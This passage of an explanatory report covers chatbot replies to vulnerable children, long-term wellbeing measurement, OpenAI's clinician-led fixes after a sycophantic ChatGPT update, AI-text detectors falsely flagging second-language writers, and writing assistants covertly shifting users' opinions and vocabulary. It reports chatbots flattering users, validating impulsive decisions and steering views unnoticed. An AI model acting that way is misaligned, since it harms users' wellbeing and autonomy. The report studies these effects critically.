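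Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and others who work with vulnerable people aged 8 to 18. The researchers used documented cases of harm to write 12 messages that such a child might send, on subjects including bullying, abuse and eating disorders, and collected replies from chatbots. Each practitioner looked at two or three of the situations, said how they would respond, then judged whether each of two chatbot replies would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same.

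The practitioners identified replies that looked appropriate but could do harm. They preferred replies that asked for more context, explained the risks and directed the child to a trusted adult. They thought a chatbot should connect children with human help rather than replace it. They didn't always agree on what good support looks like, because it depends on the child's situation.

These judgements are useful for finding mistakes that a list of forbidden content would miss. Cha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that encourages a teenager who wants to fit in at school to withdraw from classmates. The reply contains no banned words or dangerous instructions, so a filter would let it through, and the teenager might well give it a thumbs-up. But the researchers used invented messages and single replies, and didn't follow any children to see what happened to them. They learned what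 experienced practitioners would worry about, which is a good basis for a test but doesn't replace one.

### Measuring the user as well as the reply

Some harm may not be visible in any single reply. A user who mentions feeling low once probably needs a different response from one who has mentioned it more often each week for three months. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google researchers, argue that NLP should study how people change as they use a chatbot, as well as grading what it writes.

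Psychologists have spent decades developing questionnaires that measure loneliness, depression, social contact and well-being, and testing them on large groups. Researchers could give the same questionnaire before, during and after months of chatbot use to track its effects. Mitchell and colleagues also want collections of conversations that cover long periods, and training methods that reward good long-term outcomes for the user instead of immediate approval.

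They acknowledge that psychologists, other behavioural scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction, rather than NLP researchers, have led this research so far. That fits the narrow range of fields that dialogue research in NLP cites.

No company can get a billion people to fill in a loneliness questionnaire every month, so some researchers want a model to estimate the score from people's messages. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to. A model might learn that lonely people in its training data often write late at night, and then wrongly score night-shift workers as lonely. Using the estimate as a reward would make the problem worse, because the chatbot could learn to change how people write without changing how they feel. It would also require a company to keep a running record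 of its users' mental health, which many of them might not want.

Their proposal is a position paper, and the evidence for some of the risks it lists is still short-term. For example, it cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues when listing effects that appear after prolonged use, but the participants had one conversation or read one reply. OpenAI has begun work on a narrower version of the problem by helping ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. So far this work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not a gradual loss of contact with friends.

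### OpenAI's work with clinicians

Six months after the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. Psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped it define good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The company trained its default model to follow these definitions and says undesired replies fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the area.

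On OpenAI's test conversations, the share of replies that followed the guidelines rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Failures fell by 89% and 61%, respectively.

The way OpenAI chose the conversations makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. A model whose replies vary slightly each time will fail some of these cases by chance and do better on a second attempt without any training. OpenAI could have measured this effect by rerunning the old model on the same cases or by testing both models on new ones. The company does warn that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

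Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and GPT-4o, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model. The automatic scores showed a larger improvement, but the clinicians' judgements are better evidence because they come from people with clinical training.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but some agreement happens by chance. Two clinicians who each picked 70% of replies at random to call acceptable would still agree on 58%. So the clinicians shared a standard, but a loose one. On roughly a quarter of the judgements, a developer would have got a different answer by asking a different clinician, so it isn't clear what the model should learn for those replies.

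These figures all describe replies, and none measures whether users recovered sooner or fewer people harmed themselves. OpenAI could test this by randomly giving some users the new version and following both groups with the questionnaires that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, provided it first had good reason to think both versions were safe.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Much of the relevant psychology was old by 2025. OpenAI could have learned from any psychologist that people like to have their opinions confirmed. Cheng and colleagues also cite work from 2001 on how people who feel morally confirmed become more willing to act badly, and from 2007 on how people who believe they are objective trust their own prejudices more.

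But AI researchers also knew that rewarding approval was risky, so OpenAI didn't need to learn this from psychology journals. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that training on their preferences can encourage sycophancy. OpenAI's own rules discouraged it.

OpenAI's account of the April update doesn't say whether the company consulted psychologists. By its own account, the company hadn't made personal advice a primary focus and had only recently recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for it. Outside expertise might have helped most with this use. A counsellor who spent an afternoon testing the new version on the kinds of problems clients bring would have had a good chance of turning the testers' impression that it was "slightly off" into a specific warning about validating anger and impulsive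 decisions.

A simple test might have achieved the same result. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions a few hundred Reddit posts in which the poster was clearly in the wrong, and counted how often each version took the poster's side. An engineer can run that test in a day. In the summer of 2025, before OpenAI announced the results of its work with clinicians, GPT-5 already scored much lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o on SpiralBench, the automated test that Kirgis and colleagues adapted. Developers can evidently reduce flattery somewhat without a large clinical programme, although clinicians are better placed to decide how a chatbot should answer someone who is psychotic or suicidal.

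A counsellor's warning or a bad test score would have mattered only if OpenAI was prepared to delay a version that users liked. After withdrawing the April update, the company promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the doubts its testers had already raised could have stopped the update.

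## AI-text detectors and people writing in a second language

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, can harm students who have never used a chatbot. In 2023, researchers tested the detectors of the time on essays by people writing in English as a second language, and the detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays as AI-written.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

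When a language model writes, it mostly picks words to which it gives a high probability, so early detectors assumed that a text full of likely words came from a machine. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N)

N is the number of words, p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, p₂ is the probability it gave the second word after seeing the first, and so on. If every word had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely words each time. If every word had a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. If half the words had a probability of 0.5 and half had 0.05, the perplexity is about 6.3.

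A simple detector flags any text more predictable than some cut-off, and its error rate depends heavily on where the developer puts that cut-off. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces benchmark figures for GLTR, a detector based on word predictability. GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at one setting and 0.05% at a much stricter one. However, a stricter setting also misses more machine-written texts.

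Some later detectors compare the probabilities that different language models assign to a text. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing, much as hate-speech filters are trained on labelled posts.

### Why learners' essays looked machine-written

People writing in a second language tend to know fewer words and rely on common ones. After "the soup was", a model might give "hot" a probability of 5% and "scalding" 0.1%. A learner who doesn't know "scalding" will write "hot", and every choice like this lowers the text's perplexity.

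Applied linguists had studied learners' vocabulary for decades before *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) cited their work as evidence that non-native writers vary their language less. The paper draws on Batia Laufer and Paul Nation's 1995 study of lexical richness in second-language writing and the new measures of lexical diversity that Scott Jarvis published in 2002, along with research on grammar.

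But learners also make mistakes, which raise perplexity because a misspelt word is hard to predict. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found that the vocabulary effect was stronger in English and the effect of mistakes stronger in Czech, which has more complex word forms. Converted from their logarithmic measure, typical perplexity was about 12 for English essays by Chinese students and 20 for essays by American pupils. In Czech, it was about 32 for learners and 24 for native schoolchildren. The linguistic research therefore gave developers a good reason to test their detectors on learners' writing, but they couldn't have used it to predict the direction of the error in every language.

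### Seven detectors in March 2023

Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and one from OpenAI, on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT couldn't have written them. The researchers also tested the detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders for comparison.

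The detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays on average, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, so the flags were not just random errors.

To test whether vocabulary was the cause, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native. The average rate fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

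This is good evidence that word choice matters, but ChatGPT had rewritten part of every essay by the second round. The detectors classified most of the TOEFL essays as human-written just after ChatGPT had edited them, and some of their flags on the simplified American essays were arguably correct.

The sample was also small, and the TOEFL essays came from a single forum. The comparison group were children writing on other topics, so age and subject may explain some of the gap. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old, and their makers have since updated or replaced them. People still cite the 61% figure, though. In November 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) used it as evidence against detectors, citing an August blog post, *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026).

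### What newer detectors do

Al Ali and colleagues ran the 2023 essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector, and also tested it on samples of Czech essays. These are the false-positive rates, next to the 2023 averages:

| Essays | Detector | Second-language writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL and US eighth grade | Seven detectors in 2023 | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| The same essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
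| Czech, learners and schoolchildren | Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Czech, advanced learners and 16- to 18-year-olds | Plagramme | 0% | 3.5% |

The last row covers only 29 essays per group, so 3.5% is one essay. In English, Plagramme flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays, far fewer than the 48% flagged by the best detector of 2023, but that would still be a terrible rate for a tool that can start a cheating case. Its scores on the English essays had almost no relation to perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap. The rate for new essays could be higher, because the 2023 essays have been public for years and a detector company could have trained on them.

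The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. Three of the six application cycles predated ChatGPT, so almost any flag on essays from those cycles was a mistake. GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of these essays per year, and Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged at most 0.1%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted English test scores.

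GPTZero gave the team free access, but the essays and the analysis were independent of the company. The bigger limitation is that applicants to a competitive graduate school write better English than many learners. GPTZero's low rates also depend on counting only high-confidence "AI" labels. If "mixed" and less confident labels had also counted, GPTZero would have flagged 1.0% to 1.6% of the honest essays. Since each applicant wrote several, between 4.7% and 6.8% of honest applicants would have had at least one flagged.

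Other independent tests don't report separate rates for second-language writers, but they show how much detectors differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also found that Pangram's error rate was close to zero, while an open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human texts, depending on the genre.

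In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 free, publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils, about a quarter of them English learners. Twelve detectors gave learners' essays higher average scores for machine authorship than other pupils' essays, mostly by a small margin. Desklib, the most accurate detector, showed almost no difference between the two groups.

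*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) found a larger gap for Desklib, which classified 77% of learners' essays as human, compared with 85% of other pupils' essays. It's hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the paper describes a test on human-written texts only but reports precision scores that such a test could not produce.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) complicate the vocabulary explanation. They ran 13 open detectors on the original and edited versions of academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT and native speakers then edited for a professional service. False-positive rates on the originals ranged from 0% to 100%, and the four detectors based on simple word statistics all exceeded 99%. Editing raised the rate for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered it for another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%,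 so more native-sounding English won't reliably protect a writer. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't measure bias against learners.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (May 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that trained detectors still largely measure how typical a text is, and that developers can't simply train the resulting bias away. If so, the low error rates of the best commercial products may come in large part from cautious cut-offs, and a gap between native and second-language writers could reappear for customers who choose looser ones.

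### Learners who use AI to fix their English

A detector that rarely flags untouched essays may still flag one that a student wrote and then had a chatbot correct for grammar. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this with research abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on the period the abstracts came from.

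Whether those flags are errors depends on the university's rules. A teacher who allows AI help with grammar but takes an "AI" label to mean that a chatbot wrote the essay will accuse students who followed the rules. Second-language writers have the most reason to want such help. In the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues examined, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers attribute the difference to international applicants using AI more, although the programme had banned it.

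### What a 1% error rate means

Companies publish lower error rates than most outside tests find. Turnitin, whose detector is popular in education, reports 0.51% for academic writing, and Pangram reports 0.004% for its own detector, according to Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Turnitin has also reported that its error rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test its detector for *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

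Suppose a university checks 100,000 honest essays with a detector that has a false-positive rate of 1%:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 honest essays flagged

The number would be 510 at Turnitin's stated rate and 4 at Pangram's. At the 1% rate, a student who submits ten essays a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag that year, if the errors are independent.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a large gap between groups. If second-language writers wrote 20,000 of the essays and had a false-positive rate of 4%, while everyone else had a rate of 0.25%, the detector would wrongly flag 800 of their essays and 200 of the others. The overall rate would still be 1%, but second-language writers would receive four fifths of the false flags after writing only a fifth of the essays. A university therefore needs the rate for each group before it buys a detector.

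### Accusations and university policy

Some students have successfully challenged accusations of AI use. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work. In January 2026, Orion Newby of Adelphi University won a case in a New York court, which found that the university had denied Newby a proper appeal and relied too heavily on Turnitin. The account of Newby's case comes from an AI-written news brief, DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), so its details need checking.

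Neither report identifies the student as a second-language writer. The evidence that detectors have misjudged such writers is strong, but these cases don't show how often false flags have led to punishment. Many students may accept a penalty without appealing, especially if they worry about their visa or don't feel able to argue their case in English.

The DoNews brief lists Vanderbilt and Yale among the universities that have restricted or dropped detectors. The programme in the admissions study banned AI but didn't screen essays for it, and overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends that institutions agree on common rules instead of leaving the decision to individual instructors, and opposes outright bans on detectors.

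Without detection software, people still guess whether a text is AI-written. If GPTZero's labels are correct, admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues picked the AI-written essay from a pair about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Expert readers in the study by Stowe and colleagues showed no significant bias against language learners, but they were right only 45% to 53% of the time.

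Another option is to change the assignment. Goldbach, who built plagiarism-detection tools, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. The article also cites November 2026 research from England's higher education regulator and Advance HE that found students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort.

### How much linguists were needed

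Detectors affect students directly, because someone else runs their writing through the detector, usually without giving them a choice. The relevant linguistics research was already old by 2023. There is little public record of whether the companies consulted applied linguists before launch, but a developer who had read Laufer and Nation and knew how perplexity works would have had an obvious reason to test the detector on people writing in a second language.

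Such a developer could also have found the problem without reading them. Liang and colleagues, who all worked in computer science, electrical engineering or biomedical data science, found it by testing detectors on 179 essays. They used applied linguistics mainly to explain the result. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI later said it had held back a detection tool partly out of concern for students with English as a second language, so the company had considered the risk at some point.

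Fixing the bias seems to have taken even less outside help. Zou, who co-wrote the 2023 study, recommended training and testing detectors on text from more diverse users, according to Advanced Science News' *AI detectors have a bias against non-native English speakers*. Since then the best commercial detectors have largely closed the gap, at least for fluent second-language writers, whereas several accent gaps in speech recognition did not close with larger models. The most likely reasons are better training data and stricter cut-offs, although the companies don't publish enough to show how much each contributed. Both are ordinary engineering, so this case counts against the claim that fixing such faults takes expertise from outside computer science. Knowledge of how learners write would have been most useful before the launch, when developers could have used it to decide whose essays to collect.

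## Writing assistants and people who never use them

AI-text detectors affect students by processing their essays. Writing assistants could also affect people whose words no system has ever processed, but this indirect impact would be much harder to establish than a false accusation of cheating.

Suppose an email program suggests the next few words whenever a writer pauses. If millions of people accept the suggestions, their messages will contain more of the words and opinions that the model tends to suggest. Other people read those messages, adopt some of the wording or opinions, and pass them on. Someone who has never used an assistant might say "delve" more often, or think better of standardized tests, partly because of a language model.

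The evidence gets weaker along the way:

| Step | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A model favours certain words or views | Direct measurement of its output |
| Writers take up its suggestions | Randomized experiments |
| Writers' own views or vocabulary change | Randomized experiments, with results from the same session |
| The favoured words spread in public speech and writing | Comparisons before and after ChatGPT's release |
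| People who never use the systems change | Simulations and conjecture |

### Assistants with a built-in opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue in one group that social media is good, and in the other that it is bad. They made the slant strong to find out what such a model could do.

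People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains some of the effect, since it was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences.

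Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% of participants said the suggestions were unbalanced.

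Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topics | Standardized testing | Death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms, fracking |
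| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Compared with | People without an assistant, and people who read a list of the model's arguments | People without an assistant, and participants' own opinions weeks earlier |
| Warning about bias | None | Before or after writing, for some participants |

In the first experiment, people with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people without one. Opinions also shifted in the second experiment, and warnings made no difference. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

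About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, but their opinions also shifted. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between randomized groups. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. It found that people writing with AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence about the death penalty and the Eighth Amendment may still write about the Constitution.

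### How writing a view changes the writer

Social psychologists have known for decades that writing in favour of something can change what people think about it, but they disagree about why. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their words and opinions conflict, so they adjust their opinions. Daryl Bem proposed in the late 1960s that people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. On his account, someone who has written three reasons for standardized testing concludes that they favour it. Another possibility is that one-sided writing makes one-sided arguments easier to remember. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

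The older research is also less settled than it once seemed. Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large study in which students wrote essays supporting higher tuition fees. Writing the essay shifted their attitudes, but students who had a choice about writing it shifted no more than students who were told to. Dissonance theory predicts a bigger shift with a choice, because people who had no choice can blame the instructions. The study therefore supports the effect more strongly than it supports dissonance theory, the best-known explanation for it.

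All these experiments measured writers. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 people read the finished posts and label the opinions in them, but did not check whether the readers' own views had changed. The closest thing to a test of readers is the group in the 2026 study that read the model's arguments as a list, which had less effect than the assistant. If ordinary readers respond in a similar way, people who never use an assistant will be influenced less than those who do.

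But an assistant could affect non-users without changing their minds. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election, and the result affects everyone. His point applies to close elections, and nobody has shown that a commercial assistant has swung one. The experiments used much stronger slants than an ordinary product is likely to have, and they didn't test whether the new opinions lasted for weeks.

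The evidence about whole populations comes from models of society. In the simulation reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), even a neutral language model shifted collective opinion more in groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups. The study presents this result as a hypothesis to test.

### Indian essays that read more like American ones

A writing assistant can also change a writer's style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that suggested up to ten words at a time.

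To measure how alike two texts were, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They compared the lists with a standard formula:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lists' geometric lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it.

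This could simply mean that both groups moved toward the model's style. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared assisted writers in one country with unassisted writers in the other. The assistant brought Indian texts closer to unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and they are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations although they all come from 118 people.

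A second, more persuasive check used a program to predict each writer's country from the text. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without the assistant and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group. An email about taking leave doesn't need to mention Indian food or festivals, so the assistant must have changed more than the topics. Corrected grammar can't be the whole explanation either, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

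The essays about Diwali, a major Indian festival, show how cultural detail can be lost. One unassisted writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi. An assisted writer described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival, although that essay still mentioned lamps and fireworks. The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for favourite festival, and pizza or sushi for favourite food. No unassisted Indian participant chose sushi, but three assisted ones did. That is too few to show that the assistant changed anyone's answer, let alone their taste.

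Indian participants also finished 35% faster with the assistant, and Americans 30% faster, so people have a good reason to accept its suggestions. The effect on their writing may depend on how much they use it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users of a language model produced essays that closely resembled each other, while people who only asked it for advice wrote essays more like the unassisted ones. But people who choose to rely heavily on a model may already differ from those who don't.

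Everyone whose style changed in these studies was a user. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts vary less in complexity after a language model polishes them. It mentions imitation by people who don't use the models only as a possibility. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that AI-associated words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparable words fell by 4.5%. But journalists can use ChatGPT, so a word in a news story may have come straight from the model.

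### "Delve" in conversation

Speech is better evidence, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. The first studies looked at academic talks. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" had become more common in the abstracts and presentations at machine learning conferences. But speakers often script their talks, and ChatGPT may have helped write those scripts.

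In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts. Twenty words that AI overuses became about 23% more frequent on a weighted average, while their synonyms hardly changed. Individually, only five of the words rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. One of the five was "align", which is also a technical term in AI, so guests may have used it more because they were talking about AI more. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether ChatGPT caused the overall rise.

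Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to settle this with far more data, which they have since extended to April 2026:

1. They had GPT models edit texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, and noted which words the models added most. "Delve" was at or near the top.
2. They transcribed podcasts and used software to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation.
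3. For each favoured word they built a "synthetic control", a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mix so that its frequency had followed the same path as the favoured word's before ChatGPT came out.
4. They compared the word's later frequency with that of the mix.

If the mix predicted that 2% of episodes would contain "delve" and the true figure was 2.88%, the word would be 44% above expectation. These are the results for "delve":

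| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, the word appeared 7% less often than expected in the earlier period. Even the science and technology figure is fairly rough, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%.

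The synthetic controls account for trends that had already begun by November 2022, in case the favoured words were coming into fashion anyway. As a further check, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no acceleration. They also point out that "boast" and "meticulous", unlike "vaccine" or "prompt", have no obvious connection to the news or to new technology. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

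This makes a strong case that ChatGPT contributed, but some doubt remains. The study counts every episode that contains a word, including any in which the hosts made fun of ChatGPT for saying "delve". Such episodes can't explain the rise of "boast", which few people associate with chatbots.

An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that users pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed the chatbot's word choices.

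None of this shows that the words reached people who don't use chatbots, because the podcast data don't record who uses chatbots. A host might have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, a colleague's email or another podcast. Yakura and colleagues illustrate the last two routes with a computer simulation in which people copy their neighbours. When one well-connected source always uses a particular word, the word spreads to people who have no contact with that source. This shows that words can spread this way if people copy each other as the simulation assumes.

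### Why a word falls out of favour

Simple copying doesn't explain why "delve" became rarer than expected after 2024. Sociolinguists would be less surprised, because they have long studied how people use language to show who they are. In 1963 William Labov reported that residents of Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts, were more likely to use an old local pronunciation if they felt attached to the island. According to communication accommodation theory, which came later, people adjust their speech to sound more like some listeners and less like others.

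Yakura and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with "delve". Once people knew it as a ChatGPT word, anyone who wanted to sound like themselves had a reason to avoid it. Less notorious words that had also become more common, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed that way, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI's later models also use "delve" less, so people were seeing it less often, and the podcast data can't separate the two causes.

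When some people avoid the word, others may take it as a sign of uncritical AI use. This is a problem for people who had always used it or who learned their formal English from a chatbot. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help in online mental health support groups, describes a broader form of this problem. Participants expected that if some members used AI to write supportive comments, readers would start to doubt everyone's, including those of members who write every word themselves, even if their language never changed. So far, this is only what participants expected.

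### What 2.5 million papers show

Researchers adopted language models early, so scientific writing is a good place to look for larger changes. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues analyzed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences.

They tested 14,484 common words for a change of trend in 2022 and found that 796 surged (including "underscore"), 199 declined (including "good"), and 71 rose and then dropped (including "delve"). Most other trends continued much as before. The variety of words within papers showed no significant break in any of the five disciplines, and technical terms kept becoming more common. Computer science papers were growing more alike in topic long before ChatGPT, and that trend slowed slightly after 2022. Health and life sciences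 papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of the decline in their diversity disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences, ethics and funding.

Of the common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested, 1,066 changed, or about 7%. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers contain tens of millions of unique words, but many of those "words" must be names, symbols and misprints, so the comparison makes the change look too small.

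The other results are a useful check on alarming claims, but they can't rule out slower effects because there are only three years of data after 2022. In health sciences, the evidence that topics were converging faster depended entirely on 2025, so another year or two of data could change that result. The measure of word variety also covers only one paper at a time, so it could stay high even if many papers sounded the same.

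The paper and podcast studies agree more than their titles suggest, as both found that particular words surged and that "delve" fell back. Bekkerman and colleagues add that, at least in science, the topics people write about haven't yet changed as much as the words they favour.

### Measuring effects on people outside the experiment

An ordinary trial compares people who have a writing assistant with people who don't. If the users' writing also influences the non-users, the two groups become more alike, and the trial underestimates the assistant's effect. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) points out that simple comparisons in network experiments miss effects that spread through social ties.

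*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared scientists who used AI for writing with scientists who apparently didn't, but some of the second group had co-authors who did. The researchers repeated the analysis without those scientists and still found that AI users published more. Excluding them gives a cleaner estimate of the effect on users, but the study acknowledges that this doesn't show how large the effect on non-users is.

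Epidemiologists have a better method, because vaccines present the same problem: vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours. The solution is to randomize whole groups. A researcher could take 200 online forums and, in 100 chosen at random, give half the members an assistant that prefers "sofa" to "couch". Nobody in the other 100 would get it. The researcher would then look only at members without the assistant:

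effect on non-users = use of "sofa" in forums with assistants − use of "sofa" in forums without

If the rates were 30% and 27%, the effect would be 3 percentage points. This experiment would directly test the weakest step in the argument, but nobody seems to have run it with writing assistants. Using a harmless pair of words would also avoid the ethical problem of manipulating people's politics.

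### A case without an identifiable victim

The harm that writing assistants do to people who never use them is still hypothetical. The documented effects are on users, whose opinions shifted without their noticing or whose essays lost some local detail. The Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested over a mistranslation could point to the sentence that harmed him, but nobody can yet do the same for a writing assistant they never used.

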